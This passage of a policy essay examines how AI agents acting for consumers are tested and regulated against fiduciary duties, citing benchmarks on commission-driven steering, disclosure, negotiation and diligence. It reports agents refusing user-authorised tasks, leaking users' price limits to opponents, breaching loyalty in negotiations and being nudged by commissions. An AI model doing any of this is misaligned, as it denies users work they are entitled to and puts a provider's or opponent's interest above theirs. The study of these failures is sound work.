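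*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) tried to measure steering in a form that a travel company could report to its board. A small model that knew the commission wrote a message recommending a travel package, and a simulated traveller decided whether to accept. The same traveller also judged the package from a bare factual description. With one model playing the travellers, the message raised acceptances by 7.7 percentage points, a net 11 of 143 pairs. With another, it raised them by 3.5 points. The pairs were borderline cases that a message could tip, so the effect on ordinary bookings is probably smaller. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the commission from the effect of any sales language. To do that, a tester would have to keep the sales message and change only who pays.

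To test disclosure, researchers could put an email about the moved event in the agent's inbox, ask the agent only to book a room, and record whether it mentions the move before booking. They would also need a version with an unimportant change, such as a new caterer, because an agent that reported everything would pass the first version while bothering its user with trivial details. None of the benchmarks described here does this. Li and colleagues' garden hose experiment comes closest, but its agent worked for the shop, not the customer. Loyal Agents' contract requires the agent to disclose "developments", which should cover the moved event, but the project's main results include no separate score for such disclosure.

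Testers should also check to whom the agent discloses its user's information. In Dylan Liu's negotiations, models told the other side their user's limit in 2–80% of episodes, depending on the model. A simple program that followed fixed rules captured 70% of the available gain for its user, but none once Liu added a sentence stating the user's limit. This is a worst case, because Liu's simulated opponents always exploit such a disclosure, while today's models often fail to.

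### Measuring effort

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gives an agent two scores when it arranges a meeting or buys something for a user. The outcome score is the share of the available gain that the agent wins for the user. If the user would pay up to $300 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $200, a price of $220 scores 0.8 and $290 scores 0.1. The diligence score compares each step with what a simple competent procedure would have done, such as checking facts first, opening with a favourable offer, and conceding only after better options have failed.

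Models nearly always completed the task, but their outcome scores in the buying tests were at or near zero. GPT-4.1 scored low on both measures in 95% of these tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash negotiated diligently but got poor deals in roughly 90% of them. Telling the agents to consult every source and press for the best result raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.12 in buying and 0.21 in scheduling, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

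Under the combined rule, only GPT-4.1's conduct would be a breach. The other three agents made an effort, like a Delaware director who tries and fails. This limits how much the rule can help users, who would have lost nearly as much money with the diligent agents as with the negligent one. The diligence score would also penalize an agent for using a better strategy than Microsoft's procedure.

Dylan Liu's rule-following program, a second baseline, reached the right result without breaching loyalty, authority or confidentiality in 92% of scenarios, compared with 6% to 75% for the models he tested. He wrote the program knowing how the scenarios were made, so 92% is closer to an upper limit than to ordinary competence. He did not test the leading commercial models.

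### How well do models apply fiduciary standards?

In 2023 John Nay tested whether language models could apply fiduciary standards to situations drawn from American court opinions, and newer models did better than older ones. Inyoung Cheong's LoyaltyEval (2025) continued this approach, testing whether a model could spot violations of loyalty rules from the Restatements and other legal sources. Recognising someone else's breach is easier than avoiding one's own during a long negotiation, and later studies have focused on how models behave.

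Some benchmarks test only the prohibitions. *TRIDENT* (2025) draws on professional codes in finance, medicine and law, and pairs each harmful request with an expected refusal, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on those requests.

Loyal Agents included duties to act, and its results show why they matter. In an April 2026 run, OpenAI's older GPT-4o mini worked under the project's contract in 47 scenarios. It gave users a chance to confirm every transaction, and it resisted the influence of a commission in all three cases that involved one. Three cases are weak evidence, since an agent that gave in one time in three would still pass all of them about 30% of the time. A model acting as judge passed the agent in 33 of the 40 consumer cases. Most failures were refusals to do things the user had authorised. In another case, the agent acknowledged a request for a project-management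 tool but recommended nothing specific.

Results are worse when someone is working against the agent. Of the 13,755 agreements that models reached in Dylan Liu's negotiations, 48% involved a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. Giving one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a checklist of fiduciary duties made no significant difference. Liu also gave it instructions from Li and Shi (2026), *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, a benchmark that tests whether agents stay loyal to the person they represent without refusing that person's reasonable requests. The model then committed fewer breaches, but it reached a deal in only 26% of episodes instead of 59%, and its overall success fell by 7 points. An agent can become more loyal on the first two requirements by doing less of the fourth.

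### Commissions leave records and lost help does not

Suppose a provider handles a million bookings like the woman's and its agent chooses Room B in half of them. The provider's accounts show $15 million in commissions, which a court can order it to hand over without hearing from any user. The users overpaid by $20 million, so $5 million of their loss would remain.

If one event in fifty moves and the agent never mentions it, up to 20,000 users waste $220 each, or $4.4 million in total. The provider has received nothing extra, so it has no profit to surrender. A regulator would have to find out which users had news of the change in their inboxes and which of them would have cancelled. Riedl and Desai argue that agency law treats a benefit the user missed as a harm, so the main difficulty is proof.

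Software makes the proof easier in one respect. A regulator with full records could rerun an agent's booking many times, with and without an instruction to report relevant news, whereas nobody can rerun a solicitor's year to see what he would have done if he had been more diligent. Dylan Liu similarly measured the cost of disclosing a limit by replaying negotiations with and without the sentence that disclosed it. The method fails if the provider has deleted the records or retired the model. Even when it works, someone has to guess how the user would have replied.

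The positive duties would be simpler to enforce across many cases at once. A regulator could set up a thousand tests in which an event is moved, find that the agent stayed silent about the change in 300 of them, and order the provider to fix it. This resembles Delaware's oversight duty, but it would compensate nobody. The regulator would also need new scenarios, because a provider could train its agent to pass ones it had already seen.

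Regulators do not yet have an agreed test. Yao Liu observes that European, American and Chinese rules forbid manipulation or deception without specifying how to measure it, and Genasci Smith and colleagues note that no rule makes AI companies disclose their conflicts. Consumer groups may develop a test first. Greenwood reports in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* that Ben Moskowitz of Consumer Reports wants consumer organisations to develop standard tests of agents' claims. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Benchmarking and Evaluation (Agent Ratings)* describes plans for a neutral service that would rate agents on duties such as care and loyalty. Users would also need a duty they could rely on, but when Loyal Agents surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, it found that none expressly accepted one.

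### One purchase or a standing assistant

Lange's duties might not protect someone who uses a tool once, and they demand more as a user relies more on an assistant. The combined rule would apply from the first day, because an agent that can spend a user's money can already cheat her then. Both kinds of agent can follow the same four requirements, but with different consequences.

If the event moves the day after the booking, a one-off agent has finished its work and may never find out. A standing assistant that still reads her email should tell her, preferably before the free cancellation period ends. An agent without access to her inbox has nothing to tell her, although an honest effort might include asking whether the date and venue are final.

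Permission needs more care in a long relationship. Approval to book this year's trip does not cover next year's, and consent to one commission does not cover every commission the provider later arranges. The American rule that consent can cover an expected type of act would suit a standing assistant better than a blanket waiver or asking before every booking.

Disclosure can also become intrusive. After a year, the assistant may know that the woman is saving for a house, which arguably bears on every hotel she books. Mentioning it once may be useful, but a reminder with each booking would be tiresome. An ongoing assistant should let her decline such information, as agency law allows principals to do.

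### Is a duty to act too vague?

Critics can say that "honest effort" has no fixed meaning, so nobody can train a model to make one or judge whether it has. There is some evidence for this. Maier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the best AI judge, an older model, agreed with human raters at about 0.65–0.70 on factual questions and below 0.20 on more interpretive ones. In *Loyal Agents* (2026), a paper on training agents that shares its name with the Stanford project, the people who checked the scenarios agreed exactly every time on whether a user's stated constraints were valid, but only 71–86% of the time on her preferences. Microsoft admits that its outcome score suits tasks with a measurable best result and would not work for, say, a delicate message.

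These findings support a narrower duty more than no duty. Whether the agent mentioned the event before booking and whether it compared more than one hotel are factual questions. Disagreement is greatest about what the user would have preferred, and in those cases the rule requires the agent to ask.

Prohibitions can be vague too. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) says that when the definitions of misconduct do not settle a case, graders write a ruling and apply it to every model and run. For example, they decided that a company's internal rating of a customer is sensitive data if the agent sends it to that customer. Judges have worked out what "good faith" means in much the same way, one case at a time. One of the graders' rulings turned 33 runs by nine models into violations and raised the rate for Claude Opus 5.5 from 17% to 22%, so a violation rate is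 hard to interpret without the rulings behind it.

### Can a company serve its users and its shareholders?

Khan and Pozen criticized Balkin's idea of information fiduciaries in 2019. They argued that because a company's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, a duty to users would either threaten any business that depends on users' attention or be so narrow that it forbade only the worst abuses.

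Balkin and others have answered the legal part of this. Shareholders are entitled only to profits the company can make lawfully, so if the law gives users a right to loyalty, directors do not betray shareholders by respecting it. The *Massey Energy* decision, which treated profitable lawbreaking as disloyal to the company, supports that answer.

The economic part is harder. Staff whose targets depend on engagement will look for conduct that the rule does not quite forbid. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, points out that charging for the service does not remove the conflict when the person affected is not the customer, as when a hospital buys a system that helps decide a patient's treatment. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* suggests that loyalty might set public-interest or not-for-profit agents apart from commercial ones. Their providers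 would avoid the conflict with shareholders but would still have to cover their costs.

A provider that charges a flat fee and takes no commissions still saves money when its agent does less. Suppose that asking hotels for a discount costs the provider 10 cents per booking and saves the user $5.50 on average. Over a million bookings, a provider that skips this step saves $100,000, and its users pay $5.5 million more. Users would gladly pay the extra 10 cents if they could see what it bought, but they cannot see the discount they missed. A ban on commissions would not remove this conflict, but publishing how each agent's effort compares with a baseline would let users choose the more diligent provider.
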